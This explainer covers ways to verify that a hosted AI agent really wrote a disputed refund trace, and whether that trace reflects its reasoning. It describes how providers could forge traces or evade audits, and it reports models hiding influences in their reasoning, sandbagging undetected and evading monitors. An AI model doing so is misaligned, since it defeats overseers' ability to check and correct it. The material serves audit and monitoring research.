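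The average gap works well for detecting a provider that uses a cheaper model for everything, but it can miss a forger who replaces only one sentence of the refund trace. The replaced words would produce a few large gaps among thousands of zeros, which would barely change the average. The auditor should therefore also check the largest gaps. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores emphasising rare, large deviations were better at detecting a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens.

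Tolerating mismatches also gives a provider some room to choose among traces. The provider could deliberately take the second-best token wherever the scores are nearly tied, and each choice could lead to a different continuation. Ten near-ties with two options each allow up to 1,024 traces under one seed, and all of them might stay within the auditor's mismatch limit.

If an auditor can reproduce a run exactly, the check doesn't have to allow for small numerical differences. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that makes this possible by fixing the software and the order of the calculations. In 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip, the hashes of the prompt, logits and tokens all matched. Between two types of chip, the logits differed by about one part in ten million, so the auditor needs the same type of chip as the provider. The system's receipts record the random seed,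 but an operator who alone chooses the seed could still try several and keep the output it prefers.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

In some systems, the provider saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations during the run. *TOPLOC* compresses the largest values in the model's final layer into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes for a 5,000-token trace. The auditor runs the model over the same text and compares the fingerprints. In its own tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues say that its single cut-off for all models fails on small deviations such as reduced precision. Their own fingerprint detected four-bit weights from two tokens.

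Neither fingerprint would expose a substituted trace. A provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it and save the resulting fingerprint, which would match. Karvonen and colleagues call this proof of "reconstructability", meaning that the model can reach this internal state by processing the text, but may not have generated the text itself. Fingerprints are useful to a customer who suspects the provider of using a cheaper model, but for the refund, the auditor also needs the check against the seed.

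### Checking the arithmetic without repeating it

*CommitLLM*, a protocol for open-weight models, spares the auditor most of the work of running the model. LambdaClass developed it with the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems in Buenos Aires. The provider runs the model normally and returns a receipt that commits the provider to the prompt, the settings, the random numbers and a record of the calculation. If the auditor challenges some of the tokens, the provider reveals the matching parts of that record.

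Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of weights, called matrices, by lists of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying the matrix W by the list x gives y. The auditor has picked a secret random list r in advance and computed v = r·W once. They then check whether

v·x = r·y

The two sides are equal if y is correct and almost never equal otherwise, because the provider doesn't know r and so can't choose an error that would pass the check. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the check takes about 16,000 multiplications, compared with 67 million for the full calculation. This method, known as Freivalds' algorithm, can test for exact equality here because the model stores its weights as whole numbers, which computers can multiply without rounding.

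Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, still uses rounded arithmetic, so the auditor can check it only approximately. In LambdaClass's measurements on two models, with seven and eight billion weights, more than 99.8% of the values were within one step of the expected ones on a 256-step scale, and the largest difference was nine steps. A forger might be able to hide small changes within that margin.

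Recording the calculation slows the provider's text generation by 12 to 14%, and finishing each receipt adds more overhead. A routine check of a 70-billion-weight model takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor, so checking a 5,000-token trace would take six or seven seconds. These are the developers' own figures for a prototype. The receipt records the random numbers but doesn't show who chose them, so the retailer would still need an outside seed.

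### How many traces to check

An auditor who can't check every trace can check a random sample. If a share f of the traces is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of runs have falsified traces, checking 300 runs at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one. The number of checks needed depends on the share of falsified traces and hardly on the total number of runs, so 300 checks work about as well for a million runs as for ten thousand.

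The formula assumes that checking a false trace always reveals it as false. If a check does so only with probability d, the formula should use f × d instead of f. Sampling also gives little protection against rare fraud. If the provider falsifies one trace in 100,000, the same 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding a false one. The auditor should therefore always check the disputed trace itself and use the sample to judge the provider's general honesty.

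The provider must not know which runs the auditor will check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes how a provider could answer an auditor's test questions with the real model and serve everyone else a substitute. As a remedy, it proposes making the provider commit to a record of the model's internal state for each response before anyone asks to see it. The commitments added at most 2.1% to the running time with 32 requests at a time.

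Checking the traces that look most suspicious can also backfire, because the forger controls how they look. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by how unusual their records were. The top group contained nine of the 15 steps with a falsified learning rate, but only one of the 15 steps the contractor had skipped. In one case where the ranking missed every skipped step, using it took 38% longer than purely random checks to reach the same chance of detection.

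### Auditing a model without seeing its weights

Re-execution and CommitLLM require the auditor to have the weights, which the makers of closed models keep secret. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit designed for such models.

1. The provider publishes a hash of a high-precision version of its model.
2. With each response, it returns a commitment to the logits from which it picked the tokens.
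3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks for a proof only after receiving the response.
4. The provider runs the high-precision model along the same tokens and proves how far the new logits are from the committed ones.

Rounding makes the two sets of token probabilities differ slightly even in honest runs, but a lower-precision or smaller model makes them differ more. In tests of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens in honest runs. That share rose to 1.7% when the server used lower precision, and to 11% when it ran a model with eight billion weights instead.

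For a single request, the audit detected lower precision only 1.3 to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. It detected a smaller model 42 to 99% of the time. The researchers estimated the false alarm rate at below one in 100,000, using a statistical model of rare events because their few thousand honest requests produced no false alarms.

Weak detection can be enough against a provider that cheats often. If it cheats on 10% of requests and a check has a 1% chance of detecting cheating when it occurs, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider. Committing to the logits reduced the server's throughput by at most 1%. Proving one response took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but the provider would have to prove only a tiny share of its responses.

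This audit wasn't designed for cases like the disputed refund. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money and cheats on at least a tenth of its requests, and they exclude attacks that raise its computing costs. A provider that replaced one damaging trace to avoid blame would spend more and alter only one request. The auditor could ask for a proof of that request if the provider had kept the data, about a kilobyte per token. The provider would also have to commit to a seed from an outside source, because the commitments to the model and its logits don't prevent it from choosing among several runs.

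### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference shows cryptographically that a committed model produced a given output. The provider generates the proof, and the auditor can check it without receiving the weights or running the model. In some systems the proof is also zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights.

Wang and colleagues used their zkAgent system to prove a coding assistant's run and also tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For a 512-token text, making the proof took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total, and checking it took 0.42 seconds. zkAgent proves the whole text in one pass instead of proving each token separately. It can also prove where tool results came from, which would stop a provider from inventing the order details that the refund agent looked up.

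Proving the runs of larger models has become much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. An older system, zkLLM, took 30.2 trillionths, though part of the improvement comes from a faster graphics card. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) produces proofs for complete answers from GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. The table converts the figures to seconds per token.

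| System | Model | Time to prove one token |
|---|---|---|
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.40 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 0.34 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 0.70 s |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 0.39 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | about 0.02 s |

The systems ran on different machines and prove different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve's software on 32 processor threads and took 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2, or 6.5 seconds per token. Much of that time is fixed, since 32 tokens took only 1.8 times as long as 4. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts published systems at 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with an overhead of 10 to 1,000 times compared with running the model.

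Because the auditor has a finished trace, one pass through the model is enough for the proof. At Sable's rate, a 5,000-token trace would take around two minutes, or somewhat more because attention takes more work in longer texts. Older estimates were much longer. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens. It allows a separate pass of 803 seconds for every token, but the reported 803 seconds covered an input of about 2,000 tokens.

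Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so publishing them could reveal a provider's secret weights. According to *Sable*, a zero-knowledge system called FlashProve achieves a similar rate, if one counts only the weights that the model uses for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is aimed at commercial services and reduces the work by proving only a sample of the matrix multiplications.

Lim and Yong also prove only a sample of the computation. They divided a run of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights into 163 chunks, committed to the values passing between them, and proved five chunks: the first, the last and three chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes to make and 46 seconds to check. A single false chunk in the middle would have had only a 1.9% chance of being caught, and raising that to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

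A provider can avoid even that small risk if its own commitments determine which chunks it has to prove. It can forge a chunk, check whether that chunk is selected, and keep altering the forgery slightly until it isn't. Each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. The random selection therefore has to come from outside the provider, like the choice of which verdicts to prove.

### What a proof of inference leaves open

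Many proof systems require the model to calculate with whole numbers, while commercial services normally use rounded decimals. Lim and Yong compared the two versions of a small model, TinyLlama, and found that the top-ranked next token was the same at about 85% of positions. The two versions would soon produce different texts, so a provider could not serve the ordinary version and later prove the same trace with the whole-number version. It would have to serve the whole-number version. Lim and Yong add that a proof of the whole-number run is not evidence that the ordinary model ran earlier.

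A proof also doesn't show how many runs came before it. A provider can run the model ten times and give a valid proof of the tenth. The statement being proved must therefore include the outside seed and the committed prompt.

The provider could train a special version of the model that never mentions company rules in its reasoning, commit to it and use it for the retailer's tickets. Every proof would still succeed, because a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name", as Lim and Yong put it. If the provider has to publish one hash for each named model, the retailer and independent testers can at least confirm that they are all using the same model.

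Testing the committed model can also mislead. Luck and colleagues used manipulated training data to build models that passed audits and then failed on fresh data, and ordinary statistical tests did not reveal the manipulation. They propose using test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. For the refund agent, the auditor would write new tickets after the provider had committed to the weights, and use each set only once.

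### Running the model in an enclave

An enclave can tie a trace to a run with much less computation than a proof. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the chipmaker built in. This signed statement, called an attestation, has to cover the weights, the software and the settings to be useful for the refund. As with the analyser, the software inside the enclave must also sign hashes of what it reads and writes, and here it needs the outside seed as well.

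Tinfoil (2026), which sells access to models in enclaves, says its customers can verify with every request that it is serving a particular set of weights. FrasiertheLion, a Hacker News commenter who appears to speak for the company, explains that the customer's software fetches the expected hash from a public log and compares it with the attestation. A maker of closed models could publish such a hash without publishing the weights.

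Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for running a language model in an enclave on NVIDIA's H100 chip. They consider the hardware a bigger obstacle, because providers that use other chips, such as Google's own, would have to rebuild much of their equipment. Checking only some of the work inside an enclave doesn't always reduce the overhead. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces* gives an overhead of 14 to 83% for AFTUNE, a system that does this.

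Enclaves are vulnerable to more than physical attacks. Other programs on the same machine can sometimes infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use, and the chip's software can have bugs. An attacker who extracts the signing key can attest to runs that never happened, including one that produced a substituted trace. If researchers discover such a flaw three months after the refund, the auditor can't use the signature from the day of the refund to rule out that the provider had already exploited it. An auditor with the weights can instead run the trace again.

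### Who would hold the weights

The retailer has the most options if it runs an open-weight model, because the auditor can download the same weights, compare their hash with the committed one and repeat the run. For a closed model, the method depends on whether the auditor can access the weights.

| Method | Works if the auditor never gets the weights | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
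| Re-execution with a shared seed | No | Their own copy of the model |
| CommitLLM | No | The checking software and the margin allowed for attention |
| IMMACULATE | Yes | In the prototype, an enclave |
| Proof of inference | Yes | The proof system and its software |
| Enclave | Yes | The chipmaker and the software inside |

A provider could give a copy of its weights to an independent institute that repeats runs for auditors. But the weights are among the provider's most valuable secrets, and a second copy would give thieves another place to steal them. The provider could instead keep the weights on its own premises and let the auditor work on an isolated computer there. The auditor would check the hash of the weights, run the trace and leave with only the scores. The auditor would also have to supply or inspect the software, because a provider that controls both the computer and the program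 could fake a good result.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can use their method to check its own service. That would help an honest company find faults, but the customer would still be relying on the provider's word.

Whoever holds the weights has to keep them for as long as a dispute might arise, along with the software and a suitable chip. Storage is a minor cost, since a 70-billion-weight model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. Keeping an outdated chip and its software working together for several years is harder.

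The retailer would need another check if it received only a summary. A successful re-execution confirms that the model wrote the raw trace, but a second model wrote the summary that the retailer stored and the analyser read. The provider would also have to commit to the summariser's weights, prompt and seed so that the auditor could repeat that run.

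## Whether the written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

Even when the auditor has confirmed that the model wrote the refund trace, word for word, just before it paid, the trace may not give the real reason for the refund. For example, the trace might read, "The product was faulty on arrival. The customer has waited two weeks. A partial refund is fair." But suppose the customer's message also included the threat "Refund me or I'll post a bad review," which the trace never mentions. That threat may or may not have decided the case.

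A model can use information without writing it down because most of its computation never becomes text. For each token, it runs the preceding text through dozens of layers of arithmetic and adds only the resulting token to the trace. Training for reasoning models mainly rewards correct answers, not accurate accounts of how the model found them.

Researchers often discuss this problem under the single word "faithfulness", but an auditor has three separate questions:

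1. Did the text influence the answer? If the model would have paid whatever it wrote, the trace is decoration.
2. Does the text mention what mattered? If the threat decided the case, this trace does not.
3. Can a reader detect misconduct from the text? Researchers call this property monitorability.

The answers can differ. A trace that discusses the fault could affect the size of the refund and still omit the threat. If that trace also included "better not to involve a supervisor", it would still be incomplete, but it would alert a reader.

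### Hints planted in exam questions

Researchers test whether traces include what influenced an answer by planting an influence and looking for it in the trace. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how an Anthropic team did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions, such as an expert's opinion or the supposed answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

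Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the run only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the trace acknowledges relying on the hint.

The judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of the 10,276 runs that passed the third step. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably have higher rates. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 53.9% of those that cited a professor and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Young describes the last two types as social pressure, which resembles a customer's threat more than a leaked answer key does.

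These rates depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, while *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59%. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and a second way of scoring the same 10,276 runs raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The design's third step also has a weakness, because a model that wavers between two answers may switch to the hinted one by chance, and a trace that omits the hint would then be accurate.

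Even so, traces refer to the hint much more often than final answers do. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to it in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% of traces and none of the answers. A retailer that kept only the agent's replies to customers would lose most of this evidence.

Traces can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to opposite questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked whether it is shorter, and give a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictory answers ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

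### Errors planted in the trace

Hint experiments don't show whether the trace affected the answer. To test that, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes too. In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI this way, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Each model worked through 30 problems. Saffarini then made four corrupted versions of each trace: one with a wrong calculation, one with a reversed piece of logic, one with a false fact and one with a missing step. The model had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another that it worked out from scratch.

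Of the 1,320 trials, 56.1% counted as faithful. The newest large models scored 67 to 69%, older ones 50 to 59%, and the smallest 35 to 42%. Only some of the other 44% were cases of decorative reasoning, in which the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request but the error did not change its own answer. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, which uses the same data, puts these cases at about a fifth of all trials.

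An unchanged answer could also mean that the model detected the error and corrected it, but this seems unlikely to explain most cases. When Saffarini asked the models whether a corrupted trace contained an error, they detected it only 4.1% of the time with a hint and 1.5% without. A model could still redo a calculation correctly without comparing the result with the trace. The low detection rates are also a concern for a retailer that uses one model to analyse another's reasoning.

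The position of the answer in the trace can distort such tests. Many traces end with a line such as "The answer is 12." *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment that removed only this line from traces for school mathematics problems. For a model with three billion weights, removing it reduced the effect of corrupting the last part of the trace almost twentyfold. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer instead of deriving it again from the steps. The tests covered open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

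A wrong step in the written reasoning can shift the model's logits, its scores for the possible next tokens, by too little to change the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much of the answer's lead over an alternative disappears when a step is wrong, with a higher score meaning a greater loss. For a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights, the score was about 97 on school mathematics, 21 on logic puzzles and 0.6 on a bracket-matching task. The same model can therefore depend on its written steps for one task and hardly at all for another.

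### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

The third question, whether a reader can detect misconduct, became more pressing in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its trace better and is less likely to write incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

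Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its own trace, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's documentation describes lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter traces do not explain the whole decline.

OpenAI gives several reasons not to conclude that Astra routinely hides its reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's other evaluations it broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. It infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

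Measurements taken from reasoning traces can miss what a monitor needs to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts cases in which the model writes about how it will be graded or monitored. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI revised the card to stress that this count covers only what the model puts into words. A low count could mean that the model rarely considers its graders, or that it does consider them but rarely writes about it.

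Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes data through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this had not necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models reasoned without readable steps. A hash of the text would then still match, but the text would contain less of the reasoning.

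### When a task is too hard to do without writing

An incomplete trace can still be useful to a monitor. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model didn't need to write about them. A model that has to work something out in several steps is more likely to write those steps in the trace, where a monitor can read them even if the model never explains their purpose.

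To test this, METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The problems had no multiple-choice options, so a model could not easily guess. One clue, disguised as a programmer's note, gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of letters and spaces in a Latin phrase. METR treated a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the clue's answer a probability of 1% or less when it had to respond without writing any reasoning.

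METR examined 21,272 runs with such clues and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue. This test is looser than Anthropic's, because a model could give a false source for the numbers and still pass if it wrote out the arithmetic. That may be enough for a monitor, since the arithmetic shows that the model did not get the answer by solving the problem.

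METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the traces without seeing the clues and decide whether the solver had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs that did not. Detection was almost as good for clues that needed no written reasoning.

A monitor this accurate would still raise many false alarms if misconduct were rare. If 100 of a retailer's 100,000 traces involved misconduct, it would flag about 99 of them and about 3,800 harmless ones. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they often ignored otherwise. METR reports that the results held up under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning, but the models were from 2025, before Astra.

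In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score traces on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Traces from several leading models scored highly on hard problems, which adds support for reading traces. The researchers caution that the scores measure how models write by default and do not replace tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

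*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows a limit to METR's argument. In its experiment, models diagnosed difficult medical cases that they could not solve without written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced the diagnoses, but the models almost never mentioned that influence in their traces. This result is compatible with METR's because METR's models had to work out the clue itself in writing. A model can take a patient's sex into account without writing out any steps, even when the rest of the diagnosis requires pages of reasoning.

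As with the patient's sex, the agent can react to a one-sentence threat of a bad review without writing about it, so the threat's absence from the trace is weak evidence that it had no effect. A more elaborate scheme, such as splitting a refund of 900 into payments that each stay below the 500 limit for passing a case to a person, would more likely appear in the trace. As models improve, fewer schemes may need written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) proposes tracking this by measuring the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete without written reasoning.

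### Changing the refund case and running it again

An auditor can experiment on a single case to investigate why the agent made that refund, which none of these rates can establish. The commitments fix the prompt, tool results, settings, model version and trace as they were on the day. The auditor can change one of them, keep the others the same and see whether the agent still makes the refund. Without the commitments, the retailer could supply a prompt with the threat removed, or a newer version of the model that ignores threats.

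To test the threat, the auditor would change the prompt:

1. Open the recorded prompt and check it against its hash.
2. Make a second version that replaces "Refund me or I'll post a bad review" with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "Please send your reply to my email address."
3. Run each version 100 times with new random seeds and the recorded tool results.
4. Count the refunds and read the new traces.

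Suppose the agent issues a refund in 60 of 100 runs with the threat and 20 of 100 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 28 to 52 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If only six of the 60 traces from runs with both the threat and a refund mention the threat, the agent's traces usually omit a factor that affects its decisions.

This does not prove that the threat caused the disputed refund, because the agent sometimes issues refunds without a threat. If the threat never makes a refund less likely, it accounts for about 40 of every 60 refunds made under it, or two-thirds. The auditor could also run the altered prompt once with the original seed. If the agent then passed the case to a person, that would suggest the threat mattered. But one such run is much weaker evidence than the 200 runs, because once one word differs, the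 rest of the trace may change for reasons that have little to do with the threat.

An auditor can test whether the stated reason mattered by editing the trace. The auditor keeps the original prompt, changes "The product was faulty on arrival" to "The product has no fault", and lets the model continue from there. The auditor also removes "A partial refund is fair", since the model might copy that conclusion. If the model still issues a refund about as often, the fault probably had little to do with its decision.

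But the model may disregard the edited sentence because the customer's message still describes the fault. The auditor should therefore try a version that changes both the sentence and the message. They should also reword a sentence without changing its meaning. If such edits change the result just as much, the test is measuring the effect of disturbing the text, not the effect of the stated reason.

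The logits allow a finer comparison. Suppose the model has finished the original trace and the next token will be "pay", with a logit of 5.0, or "escalate", with 4.6. At a temperature of 1, and ignoring all other tokens, the probability of "pay" is

1 / (1 + e^(4.6 − 5.0)) ≈ 60%

The auditor now replaces the threat in the prompt but leaves the trace unchanged. If the logit for "pay" drops to 4.2, its probability falls to about 40%. The trace is the same in both cases, so the threat must have affected the decision without passing through the text. If the probability stays at 60%, the threat may still have influenced which arguments the model wrote, and the auditor needs the full runs to find out.

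Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest another way to use altered cases. They measured whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs, and found that explanations consistently help, though imperfectly. An observer who read the refund trace would expect the agent to still pay if the threat were removed, and to refuse if the product had no fault. The auditor could record such predictions before running the altered tickets.

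Recording the planned edits in advance also protects the retailer. An auditor who tries 20 irrelevant edits, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent cause. The auditor can commit to the list of edits before the runs begin, just as the retailer committed to its trace.

An auditor without the weights can send altered prompts as ordinary requests for as long as the provider offers that version of the model. But editing the raw trace or reading all the logits normally requires the provider's help. The tests may also fail if the model detects an audit and behaves differently, a problem OpenAI acknowledges in its evaluations of Astra.

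### Committing to the model's internal state

OpenAI concluded from Astra's results that auditors need techniques beyond reading the trace. They could, for example, examine activations, the numbers that a model computes in each layer as it processes a token. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts or plans. If a provider committed to the activations on the day of the refund, an auditor could examine them years later with tools that do not exist yet.

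The storage needed varies widely. The table gives rough sizes for a model like the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, which has 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per layer for each token, and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The sizes assume two bytes per activation and per logit in the full list.

| Data stored | Per token | For a 5,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| Token ID | 4 bytes | 20 kilobytes |
| The 20 highest logits, with token IDs | 160 bytes | 0.8 megabytes |
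| Activations from one layer | 16 kilobytes | 82 megabytes |
| All logits | 256 kilobytes | 1.3 gigabytes |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 megabytes | 6.6 gigabytes |

At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing every layer's activations would cost about 13 cents a month for one trace and about $130,000 a month for a million. A server that writes 50 tokens a second for each of 32 customers would also have to save about two gigabytes of activations a second.

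Logits take much less storage and also help verify that a run took place. Guo and colleagues suggest that a provider could delete its logged data after a set period if nobody asks for an audit. For the refund, that period would have to exceed six months. The logits show which alternatives the model nearly chose, such as "escalate" instead of "pay", but not why it chose one over the other.

A provider that still has the weights may not need to store activations, because it can run the committed token IDs through the model once and recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. A stored copy is mainly useful if the weights or the original hardware may no longer be available. It would matter more for models that reason by passing lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing tokens. Such a model leaves no text to feed back in, and small rounding errors could build up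 over a long replay, so the stored numbers would be the most dependable record of its reasoning.

Activations need at least as much protection as the trace. Someone with both the activations and the model may be able to recover much of the text, including the customer's personal data, and a large collection of activations could help a competitor copy the model. A provider would therefore probably keep the activations itself and let an auditor examine them on its premises. The retailer would hold only a salted hash of them.

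Even authentic activations have to be interpreted, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recognise a concept from a model's activations. Suppose a probe for threats gives a high score just before the agent pays the refund. The model had read a threat in the customer's message, so its activations unsurprisingly contain information about one, but the score does not show that this information affected the refund.

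To test for an effect, researchers use patching, which replaces some activations with those from another run and checks whether the answer changes. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, used patching to estimate how much of an answer's dependence on the input passes through the written reasoning. They call this share CMI and define a bypass score as

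bypass = 1 − CMI

A score near 1 means that the text had almost no effect on the answer. The researchers had tried to train models to reason faithfully by penalising unfaithful text, but found that answers were often causally independent of the reasoning text, even when it was long and detailed. In the refund example, an auditor could replace the activations for the threat with those for the neutral sentence and see whether "pay" becomes less likely. This requires the weights as well as the activations, because the model has to finish its computation using the replacement activations.

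The auditor also has to trust the tool used to analyze the model's activations. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces*, which proposed commitments to a model's internal state to detect substitution, uses a sparse autoencoder. This tool translates activations into a list of active features. The features take less space to store than the activations, but later auditors can examine only what the tool picked out. Researchers also have to interpret each feature, usually by looking at texts that activate it, and may label one "threat" when it responds to any complaint. Before relying on such a tool, the auditor should test it on new tickets with and without threats and measure how often it is wrong.
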